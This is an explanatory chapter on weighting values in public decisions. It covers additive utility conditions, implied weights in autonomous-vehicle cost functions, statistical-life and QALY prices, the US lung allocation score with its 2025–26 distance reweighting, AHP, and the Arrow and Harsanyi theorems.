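A weighted sum also assumes that the values can be added at all. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for this in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The main one is *preferential independence*, which means that the amount of one value people would give up for another does not depend on the levels of the remaining values. Suppose the city also cares about cost. If it would pay £2 million for ten more points of coverage when it saves 80 lives a year, it must be willing to pay the same when it saves 100. If there are at least three values and every pair meets this condition, then under some technical assumptions each value can be given a scale so that adding the scores ranks the options correctly. With only two values, there is no third to hold fixed, so a further condition is needed on how trade-offs at different levels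 relate to each other.

Those scales may be curved, so that going from 10% coverage to 20% matters more than going from 80% to 90%. An additive formula can allow for this by giving less credit for each further point, but the city's formula treats every point as worth the same number of lives.

Preferential independence fails when one value is useful only in the presence of another. Suppose the city adds a column for the care that crews can give on arrival. The city should pay much more for faster arrivals if crews carry defibrillators and know how to use them than if they can do little except drive, but an additive formula gives the same credit for speed in both cases. The QALY avoids this mistake by multiplying years of life by quality of life, since adding them would give credit for perfect health during zero years.

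Decisions under risk need a stricter condition, *additive independence*. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of 100 lives with 80% coverage or 80 lives with 40%, and a second gives an even chance of 100 lives with 40% coverage or 80 lives with 80%. Each number of lives and each level of coverage is equally likely in both gambles, so every additive formula gives them the same expected score, whatever its weights or curves. An official who wants to avoid a year in which everything goes badly would prefer the second gamble. That preference seems reasonable, but no additive formula can represent it.

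### Weights that engineers tune

A lot of automated software makes trade-offs without anyone having consulted the public or an ethicist. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), the planning module of a self-driving car repeatedly chooses among possible paths, normally by minimising a *cost function*, a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Wang calls the method "pragmatic, not normative", because nobody claims that the weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

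The weights still distribute risk. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and overtaking would save six seconds but add a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision. If the cost function assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of delay, the car will overtake whenever the penalty for a collision is below 60 million, the equivalent of about two years of delay. Engineers who adjusted the weights until the overtaking looked natural may never have considered the choice in those terms.

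Outsiders can sometimes work the weights out from a system's behaviour. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, considers systems that must choose between two actions, such as braking for an object or driving on. The object may be a pedestrian or a harmless bag. The car brakes when its suspicion score passes a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more pedestrians at the price of more needless stops. If the designers chose the threshold that minimises the total expected loss, the two effects must balance there:

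loss from a needless stop / loss from a missed pedestrian = (extra share of pedestrians caught / extra share of bags braked for) × (number of pedestrians / number of bags)

Suppose that of every 5,000 objects, 100 are pedestrians and 4,900 are bags, and that a slightly lower threshold would make the car brake for another 1% of the bags and another 0.1% of the pedestrians. The car would then make 49 more needless stops for every 0.1 more pedestrians it braked for, or 490 per pedestrian. Designers who kept the original threshold treated one missed pedestrian as equal to 490 needless stops.

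Bontempi recovered ratios of this kind for 20 simulated systems. The method assumes that the threshold was the best for some set of weights, so a carelessly chosen threshold would yield weights that nobody held. But the method also reveals a problem with moving a system to a new place. Bontempi imagines a car that learned to drive in the Arizona desert and now drives in the centre of Naples. If 1,000 of every 5,000 objects there are pedestrians and the car's error rates stay the same, its threshold implies only 40 needless stops per missed pedestrian. Someone in Naples who is content with the car's driving has therefore accepted a much lower weight on human life than its designers intended.

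### Asking people to choose

A city could instead estimate the weights from residents' choices. A survey might offer pairs of imaginary policies, such as 95 lives with 50% coverage and 85 lives with 75%. Anyone who picks the second policy values a percentage point of coverage at more than 0.4 lives. With enough answers, a statistician can find the weights that best predict them. In the analytic hierarchy process, which helped set the weights in the American score for donor lungs, people compare the values themselves instead of whole policies.

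It may be better to show people the consequences of various weights before they commit to any. Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues did this for allocating livers from deceased donors. One of their candidate rules ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies on American transplant records and plotted the results, including total deaths, transport distance and differences in access between regions. They left the choice among the undominated policies to policymakers. Most people can judge a forecast of deaths and regional gaps in access more easily than the size of a distance penalty.

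### Prices for safety and health

Governments make too many decisions to survey the public about each one, so they keep lists of standard prices. Once safety, travel time and pollution all have prices, those prices serve as the weights.

The price for safety is the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the British figure for a road death at £2,411,659. The American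 figure is more than four times the British one, partly because it comes from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while the British one comes largely from surveys.

At the British price, the ambulance question is whether one more percentage point of coverage is worth about £1.2 million a year. HM Treasury stresses that the figure is the value of a small change in risk and "is not the value of a life", and that leaving it out would in effect value safety at zero. It adds that these averages are not meant for emergencies or rescues, so nobody should use them to decide whether to send a helicopter for a stranded climber. Choosing where ambulances wait is closer to the planning decisions the averages are meant for, because nobody yet knows who will need an ambulance.

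For medicines, the usual price is a ceiling on what a health service will pay per QALY. In April 2026 NICE began to apply a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. A drug that adds two QALYs and costs £64,000 more than existing treatment costs an extra £32,000 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one. For ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000. England's health department uses £70,000 per QALY when it appraises policies, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). The United States has no national ceiling, and in 2010 Congress barred Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a price per QALY to decide what it covers.

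Part of the difference between the British figures is legitimate. The £70,000 estimates what people would pay for a year of good health, whereas a ceiling on cost per QALY under a fixed budget should reflect what the same money would achieve elsewhere. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the health service can produce another QALY for about £13,000. If so, for each year of healthy life that patients gain from a drug at £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose about 2.3. The paper also points out that the original range was set by deliberation without evidence on what the money would otherwise buy, and that the recent rise followed pressure from the US government in trade negotiations.

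NICE answers that the government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health. That is a fair defence of political control over the budget, but it does not explain why the service should pay more for a QALY gained from a new drug than for one gained by shortening a waiting list.

### When the rich will pay more

The main objection to prices based on willingness to pay is that people with more money will pay more. Suppose each resident of a rich district would pay £200 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, and each resident of a district with a quarter of the income would pay £50. The value of a statistical life is then £2 million in the first district and £500,000 in the second. A city that used these figures would rather save one life in the rich district than three in the poor one. Yet the poorer residents would pay less because they have more urgent uses for the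 money, not because they care less about staying alive.

Agencies usually avoid this result within a country by using one average for everyone, but in 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a value for children that was twice the adult one. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw no sound rationale for the approach. The commission has gone back to a single value, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

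A single average can also harm the people it seems to protect. If poorer residents have to pay for a safety measure themselves, the average may justify a measure they would rather give up for lower rent. The original problem also returns in comparisons between countries. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, offer interim values for policies on health, climate and the environment, but say that analysts must also report who gains and who loses, because the values depend on income.

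Economists' standard reply is to use *distributional weights*. An extra £1,000 is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one, so analysts multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight before they add them up. The formula from HM Treasury is:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

The incomes are adjusted for household size. A group with half the national income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with twice the national income gets 0.41. If those are the incomes of the two districts, the weighted value of a statistical life is about £1.23 million in the poor district and £0.81 million in the rich one, so the order reverses. With an exponent of 1, both would be £1 million.

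The reply works, but the result depends on the exponent, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. HM Treasury took 1.3 from a review of international evidence. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives estimates from 1.0 to 1.5, and uses 1.0 to compare present with future generations. Across that range, a pound for the poor district counts four to eight times as much as a pound for the rich one. Analysts must show the unweighted results beside the weighted ones, so a minister can see when the weights have changed the answer. Data on what people buy alone cannot settle the exponent, because choosing it means judging how much a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

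## A worked case: the score that allocates donor lungs

Since March 2023, the United States has used a weighted sum to determine which patient gets the first offer of a donor's lungs. Software calculates a *composite allocation score* for each compatible patient on the waiting list, and the organisation that recovers the lungs is meant to offer them in order of score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing organs, publishes the weights and formulas, so anyone can check how the score ranks two patients.

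Under the previous rules, patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital came first. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, point out that a patient 248 miles away could therefore get lungs ahead of a sicker one 252 miles away. The new score made distance one consideration among several. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights:

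| Part of the score | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | A short life expectancy over the next year without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | A long life expectancy over the five years after a transplant |
| Candidate biology | 15 | A blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors (5 each) |
| Patient access | 25 | Being under 18 (20), having donated an organ (5) |
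| Placement efficiency | 10 | A short distance from the donor hospital |

The maximums add up to 100, so each is also a percentage weight.

Suppose type O lungs become available and two adults, Ruth and Carl, are waiting. Without a transplant, Ruth can expect to live for half of the coming year and Carl for 80% of it. If *s* is that share of the year, the formula is:

waiting-list points = 25 × (25^(1 − *s*) − 1) / 24

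Ruth gets 4.17 points and Carl 0.94. The curve is much steeper for the sickest patients, and a patient expected to live for only a tenth of the year gets 17.8. Points for survival after transplant rise in a straight line, by five for each expected year. Ruth can expect 3.5 years and Carl 4.

Ruth has blood type O, which earns the full five points because type O patients can receive only type O lungs. Carl's type A earns 0.30. Ruth is also short, and half of all donors' lungs would be the wrong size for her, which adds 0.45. For Carl, 20% would be the wrong size, which adds 0.08. Her hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor and his is 100.

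| Part of the score | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 4.17 | 0.94 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.50 | 20.00 |
| Candidate biology | 5.45 | 0.38 |
| Patient access | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 7.69 | 8.84 |
| Total | 34.81 | 30.16 |

Ruth gets the first offer. Waiting-list survival has five times the weight of blood type, yet her blood type gives her a larger advantage over Carl (4.70 points) than being sicker does (3.23). A part's weight sets the most points it can contribute, and its curve determines how much of that maximum separates two actual patients.

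### Where the weights came from

OPTN began by asking people involved in lung transplants what mattered to them. One of its methods was the *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A respondent compares two criteria at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Her answers fill a matrix:

| | Urgency | Survival after transplant | Efficiency |
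|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Survival after transplant | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

This respondent gave only the three numbers above the diagonal. The numbers below it are their reciprocals, because efficiency must be a quarter as important as urgency if urgency is four times as important as efficiency.

To get the weights, an analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root, because there are three criteria. The results are 2, 1.14 and 0.44. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 56%, 32% and 12%. (Saaty used the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.)

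The answers do not fit together perfectly. If urgency is twice as important as survival after transplant, which is three times as important as efficiency, urgency should be six times as important as efficiency, but she said four. Saaty's consistency check measures the size of such discrepancies. The largest eigenvalue of a perfectly consistent matrix equals the number of criteria, *n*, and inconsistency makes it larger:

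consistency index = (largest eigenvalue − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

Here the eigenvalue is 3.018 and the index is 0.009. The analyst divides the index by the average index of matrices filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria, and gets a ratio of 0.016. By Saaty's rule of thumb, any ratio up to 0.1 is acceptable. If she had called efficiency twice as important as urgency, the ratio would have been 0.63, and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider.

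The check finds contradictions, but a consistent respondent may still not know how many miles and how many days of life she is comparing. Swing weighting is meant to solve this problem.

OPTN used these answers to set the 15% weight for candidate biology, but according to Valapour and colleagues, the committee responsible for lung policy wanted to see the likely consequences before it set the weights for urgency, survival after transplant and efficiency. The researchers simulated six versions of the score on patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Under the old rules, 435 simulated patients died waiting.

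| Weight on efficiency | Deaths if urgency and survival after transplant count equally | Deaths if urgency counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The score that OPTN adopted matches the version with 260 deaths. Doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented another 29, but fewer lungs would have gone to the patients who could expect to live longest with them. The simulation could not show whether this tradeoff was worthwhile because it followed recipients for only two years, while the score counts five.

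### What monitoring found

The simulations predicted that type O patients would receive transplants faster, at a rate of at least 1.84 per patient-year instead of 1.54, but their transplant rate fell soon after the score came into force. In a personal comment on the policy in 2026, Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, wrote that the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing the old rules' priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor. By his account, type O patients then faced more competition for the only lungs they can use, because type O lungs are compatible with every blood type.

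OPTN revised the points for blood type in September 2023. Its lung committee later compared the two years after this correction with the last two years of the old rules (OPTN 2025, minutes). Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly among patients with types O and B. Patients of every blood type received transplants at a higher rate and after a shorter wait, but type O patients gained least, so the gap between them and other patients widened. About 14.5% of type O donors' organs were going to patients with other blood types, some of whom were not especially ill (OPTN 2025, May minutes).

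Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, review the early studies and also find more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Access seems to have improved for women and short patients. But lungs travelled farther, and more of them went to patients out of ranked order. Hartwig chaired the lung committee, so this is an insider's assessment. Before-and-after comparisons also cannot separate the score's effects from those of other changes in transplant medicine.

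In October 2025 the committee planned to help type O patients again. These patients already had all five points for blood type, so changing the curve alone could do little for them. In simulations, a higher weight on blood type narrowed the gap without increasing total deaths or travel. But the OPTN Board told the committee to deal first with the lungs that went to patients out of turn.

### The vote to give distance more weight

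Placement *out of sequence* means the organisation with the lungs skips patients on the ranked list. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. HRSA argued that the practice had increased with the new score, especially in regions where transport had become harder.

Some people at the committee's meetings doubted that distance was the main cause. A representative of one procurement organisation said the organisation had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year, four because the donor's family or hospital set a time limit and one because a hospital declined late. A committee member pointed out that hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient. Working through the first 20 patients could therefore take 11 hours, even if the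 hospitals were close together.

The committee nevertheless simulated three new distance curves at various weights. It could not simulate skipping directly, so it used travel distance and the number of transplant programmes near the top of the list as proxies for how complicated a placement would be. One option raised the weight on efficiency to 15% and sharply reduced the points for hospitals more than 400 nautical miles away. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes, this shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and cut the median number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Children received slightly fewer transplants, and the shortest patients possibly did too.

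On 17 November, twelve members voted to leave the score alone and continue monitoring. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change, nine chose this one and three abstained. Three days later the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of that meeting, out-of-sequence placement had already fallen almost to its level before the new score. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once scrutiny eased, and what the decision would mean for the stalled plans to introduce similar scores for other organs.

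To make room for the extra five points, the Board multiplied every other part by 85/90. Waiting-list survival, survival after transplant and patient access each went from 25 points to 23.61, and candidate biology from 15 to 14.17. A proportional cut leaves the exchange rates among those parts as they were and makes all of them cheaper relative to distance. For Ruth and Carl, the result is a different winner:

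| | Ruth, before | Carl, before | Ruth, after | Carl, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except distance | 27.12 | 21.32 | 25.61 | 20.14 |
| Distance | 7.69 | 8.84 | 6.75 | 13.20 |
| Total | 34.81 | 30.16 | 32.36 | 33.34 |

Ruth used to lose 1.15 points relative to Carl for being farther away, and she now loses 6.45. The higher weight alone would have raised the loss to 1.73 points, and the new curve alone would have raised it to 4.30. With only one of these changes, she would still have come first. The published weight on efficiency rose by half, but the disadvantage of distance for this pair of patients grew more than fivefold.

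### The objections

The change took effect on 7 May 2026, and the public consultation ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to OPTN (2026). Patients, surgeons and professional societies asked the Board to reverse it. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reported that nearly 350 people had commented through its website, which offered a template letter. The number of comments therefore partly reflects how well the campaign was organised, but readers can check the main claims against the committee's papers.

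The Board took five points from existing parts of the score, about 3.6 from the two survival parts and candidate biology and 1.4 from patient access. Several comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* say that all five came from the parts that describe a patient's medical condition. The directors of a lung transplant programme in Tampa wrote that all five came from medical urgency, which lost 1.4. They also worried about older patients with scarred lungs, who already score poorly on expected survival after a transplant. The smaller weight on that part helps those patients a little, though the new distance curve may hurt them more.

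Commenters were right that the committee opposed the change. The minutes record no votes for any of the new options at first, but nine members then named the Board's eventual choice as the best fallback, which commenters usually left out. Commenters were also right that out-of-sequence placement was falling before the score changed, so it will be hard to tell whether the new weights caused any later improvement.

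The most serious claim is that more patients will die waiting. The committee's simulations suggest this but do not establish it. In the 2022 simulations, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% added nine deaths over two years, but this was with the old distance curve and with all five percentage points taken from the two survival parts. A representative of the national transplant registry warned the committee that deaths on the list are too rare to reveal a small effect quickly, and that counting them could miss patients who survive the wait but reach surgery much sicker.

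The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected both to the evidence and to the use of emergency powers. Sinha argued that a change that could wait nearly six months to take effect was hardly an emergency. This criticism seems fair, since OPTN (2026) was still preparing to implement the change in February, which would have left time to consult first.

Sinha also proposed taking the five points entirely from the priority for children, arguing that no adult could outrank a child even if that priority fell from 20 points to 15. Under the formula, however, some adults could. An adult who can expect to live for a tenth of the year gets 17.8 points for urgency. With the reduced priority, a 15-year-old who can expect to live for 80% of the year would get 15.9 points for urgency and age together. If the two were equal in every other respect, the change would therefore move the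 adult from below the teenager to above.

The emergency change expires twelve months after its effective date, which would be in May 2027, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. The Board's agenda for 20 August 2026 included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers but no vote on the lung score (OPTN, 2026). The type O patients whom the committee had set out to help now get 4.72 points for their blood type instead of 5.

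### Asking about results instead of patients

People who weigh urgency against efficiency have to guess how their answers will affect the number of deaths. One remedy is to show policymakers the simulated results of many policies, as Bertsimas and colleagues did for livers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues instead asked people to choose between results and used the answers to design a policy (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, 2026). They argue that comparing patients or their attributes confuses the means of an allocation system with its ends.

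Each question presented two imaginary heart-transplant systems. In one, the second system had 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than the first and gained 0.7 more years of life per donor heart, but gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could prefer either system or call the choice too close. The researchers assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of six outcomes, so every answer ruled out some combinations of weights. An algorithm chose questions to narrow down the remaining combinations quickly, and stopped when it could estimate the weights to a set precision.

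The 26 respondents, recruited from academic communities, needed 39.8 questions on average, and between 17 and 74. Their average weights were:

| Outcome | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of patients who receive a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
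| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance travelled per heart | 0.04 |

Each respondent then answered ten more questions. The estimated weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding the questions that respondents had called too close. Language models that also read respondents' written explanations did no better, which is some evidence that a weighted sum was adequate here.

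The researchers trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the average weights and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. They compared each policy with the best possible result for an allocator that knew in advance which donors and patients would appear. The current American policy achieved 0.66 of that maximum, and the neural network achieved 0.95.

Both figures measure success by the utility function that the researchers elicited and then optimised. That function uses the average weights of 26 people in academia. The current policy was not designed to maximise it, so its lower score is unsurprising, and other respondents would have produced different figures. The results for individual outcomes are more persuasive because they do not depend on the weights. The new policy did better on five of the six outcomes, raising the years of life gained per heart from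 4.5 to 10.1. It did worse only on distance, which rose from 610 miles to 731. These results are still simulated, and the life-years are predictions.

A much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, reached 0.92 without eliciting anyone's preferences. Most of the improvement over the current policy therefore came from prioritizing life-years gained. The elicited weights added a smaller improvement, mainly because more transplants went to disadvantaged patients.

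Respondents also disagreed a good deal. The weight they gave waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The researchers scaled each person's six weights to add up to 1, then averaged each weight across respondents. This method treats the respondents' utility scales as if they shared a unit.

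## Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding up utilities makes sense only if one unit represents the same gain for everyone. Suppose the ambulance city has two residents, Maya in the centre and Leo in the outer district, and works out a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for each. Maya likes policy A best and C least, and finds B as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Leo likes C best and A least, and finds B as good as a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A.

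| Policy | Maya | Leo | Total | Total with Leo's numbers × 5 | Total with Maya's numbers × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

B has the highest unweighted total, but each person's unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Leo's numbers by five changes none of his preferences, even between lotteries, yet it gives C the highest total. Multiplying Maya's by five instead gives A the highest total. B comes first only if one unit on Leo's scale is worth between 0.5 and 1.75 units on Maya's, and we cannot tell from their choices whether it is.

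The zero points don't affect which option has the highest total, because adding 10 to each of Leo's numbers would raise every total by 10. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparisons of *levels* ("Leo is worse off than Maya") from comparisons of *differences* ("Leo would gain more from this than Maya would lose"). A sum requires only comparisons of differences, as do most everyday decisions. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert may want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, whichever friend is happier to begin with.

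### Robbins's objection

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparisons of one person's gain with another's have no scientific basis. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, he criticized a common argument for redistribution: the more money a person has, the less she values another pound, so a rich person values a pound less than a poor person does, and moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that a person values each extra pound less as she gets richer, but denied that this implies anything about how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. The distributional weights that the British Treasury recommends rely on reasoning similar to the argument he criticized.

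Robbins asked what evidence could settle a disagreement. If we disagree about whether Maya prefers A to B, we can ask her or watch her choose. If we disagree about how the satisfaction one man gets from £1,000 compares with what another gets from £2,000, asking them would not settle it, because each might claim to get more. A blood test would not measure their satisfaction either. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call this hateful, but we could not prove it false, any more than we could prove that everyone has the same capacity for satisfaction.

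Robbins thought that people could still defend redistribution by appeal to their ultimate values, and that treating everyone as equally capable of satisfaction might be a convenient assumption. In a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". That is less true for an engineer who hopes to learn the weights from data on people's choices than for a finance minister who is willing to make a value judgement openly.

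### Arrow's theorem

If we cannot compare people's gains, we might try to manage with their rankings alone. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this is impossible under conditions that look mild. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Arrow asked for a rule that turns everyone's rankings into one social ranking and satisfies the following:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a complete and transitive social ranking whatever rankings people have.
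- *Pareto*: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does society.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences society always follows.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. The usual proof shows that any rule satisfying the first three has a dictator. A group is *decisive* over two options if society adopts the group's preference between them when everyone else has the opposite preference.

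Suppose a group is decisive on A against B. Let its members rank A above B and B above C, while everyone else puts B first. Society ranks A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees. By transitivity, society ranks A above C, however the others rank those two. Independence means that opinions about B cannot affect society's ranking of A and C, so the group is also decisive on A against C. Similar steps show that it is decisive on every pair of options.

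Now divide a decisive group into northerners and southerners, and suppose people have these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners in the group | A | B | C |
| Southerners in the group | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

Society ranks B above C because the whole group does. If it also ranks B above A, it agrees with the southerners against everybody else. If it does not, it ranks A at least as high as B and therefore above C, which only the northerners wanted. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto condition, so repeated division eventually leaves one person, who is the dictator.

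Sen concluded from the theorem that Arrow's conditions exclude the information a reasonable rule would use. This is a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn, that there is no reasonable way to combine people's interests. Peitler and Schlag (2024) retell an example by Pearce in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Four of five children prefer option X to option Y because X gives them 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which Y would cure. A rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions must treat this case exactly as it would treat five children choosing between two flavours of ice cream, where four prefer one flavour and the fifth prefers the other.

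### Which comparisons permit which rules

Replacing the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not escape Arrow's theorem if we still cannot compare people. Independence requires the rule to rank any two options using only each person's utilities for those two. Since we can choose each person's unit and zero point separately, we can rescale any gap between two utilities into any other gap in the same direction. The rule can therefore use only each person's ranking, so the theorem still applies.

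The more information we have about how one person's utility compares with another's, the more rules we can use to combine them. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise these rules for engineers in *Welfarist Control Design*, drawing on results that economists proved in the 1970s and 1980s. They keep the Pareto and independence conditions and also require that tiny changes in utilities never cause a jump in the social ranking.

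| What we can compare between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Always follow one particular person |
| Levels only | If the rule treats everyone alike, maximise the utility of whoever is in a fixed position, such as the worst off |
| Differences only | Maximise a weighted sum, or a plain sum if the rule treats everyone alike |
| Levels and differences | Maximise the average, with or without an adjustment for how unequal people are |

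In the ambulance example, choosing the policy with the highest number for its worst-off resident gives B, where that number is 0.6. If we add 2 to all of Leo's numbers, Maya is worst off under every policy and the same rule gives A, but B still has the highest sum. A rule based on the worst off therefore requires levels that are comparable between people, while a sum requires comparable units.

Harsanyi points out that if people's utilities are cardinal, anyone who can compare their levels can also compare their differences. Suppose Maya is as well off under policy A as Leo is under C, and as badly off under C as Leo is under A. Then the gap between the two policies is the same size for both people. These two matching points fix the conversion between their scales. The "levels only" case therefore arises when each person's scale is only ordinal.

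Hall and colleagues apply the table to a power grid that cannot accept all the electricity from households' solar panels. If the operator knows how much a lost kilowatt-hour costs each household, it can minimise the total cost. If it can tell only which household is worst affected, it can minimise that household's loss. If it cannot compare households at all, they suggest relaxing independence slightly. The operator then measures each household's gain over a fixed benchmark, such as the grid taking no solar power, and multiplies the gains together. Changing the unit for one household's gain multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

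### Harsanyi's theorem

The table assumes that comparisons are available and asks which rules can use them. In 1955 Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by a different route, using people's attitudes to risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives his theorem three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that person meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
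- The overall ranking of lotteries meets them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights, represents the overall ranking. The ambulance example illustrates why. Suppose there is an outcome Z that Maya and Leo both rate at 0, and let its overall utility be 0 as well. Let the overall utility of policy A be *a* and that of C be *c*. Now compare two lotteries:

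- a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of Z
- a 35% chance of A, a 30% chance of C and a 35% chance of Z

Maya's expected utility is 0.35 in both, and Leo's is 0.30 in both. Each is indifferent, so by the third premise the lotteries are equally good overall. By the second premise, their overall expected utilities must then be equal:

0.5 × (overall utility of B) = 0.35*a* + 0.30*c*

so the overall utility of B is 0.7*a* + 0.6*c*. That is Maya's utility times *a* plus Leo's utility times *c*, and the same reasoning works for any other option. Both weights are positive because A is better than Z for Maya and no worse for Leo, while C is better than Z for Leo and no worse for Maya.

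Some versions of the theorem, including the one in *Measure of Morality* (2025), assume that the set of outcomes covers every combination of utilities, which guarantees that something like Z exists. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), an overall ranking that violates the Pareto premise only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

The second premise is more controversial. Suppose A and C are equally good overall. The premise then implies that tossing a coin between them is as good as choosing either, although the toss gives both residents a chance and choosing A gives Leo none. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. One can reply that the fairness of the procedure belongs in the description of the outcome, but then the utilities must depend on more than where the ambulances wait.

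The theorem also doesn't determine the weights *a* and *c*. Harsanyi showed only that a consistent planner acts as if comparing Maya's gains with Leo's at some fixed rate. To know the weights, we would already have to know how good it is overall to give Maya her favourite policy and how good it is to give Leo his. If we multiply Leo's numbers by five, his weight falls to a fifth and the ranking does not change.

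Sen and the economist John Weymark raised another objection, which would apply even if we knew the rate. Harsanyi's sum adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while utilitarians want to add welfare, and the two may differ. Maya's 0.7 for policy B tells us which gambles she would accept. She may accept them because B is nearly as good for her as A, or because she dislikes risk. Suppose that each resident's utility is the square root of their welfare, so that their welfare is the square of the number in the table:

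| Policy | Maya's welfare | Leo's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B ranks first by the sum of utilities and last by the sum of welfare. Harsanyi's premises hold in this example, yet the rule that follows from them gives extra weight to gains for people who have little welfare, so it is not utilitarianism.

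Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether the welfare column means anything. The classical utilitarians could say that B was better for Maya than C and worse than A. But Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not specify a single scale for how much better. If so, the dispute is about what "well-being" means, and Harsanyi did not confuse utility with some other quantity. He proposed a precise meaning for a vague word and then showed that utilitarianism, understood in that way, follows from his premises.

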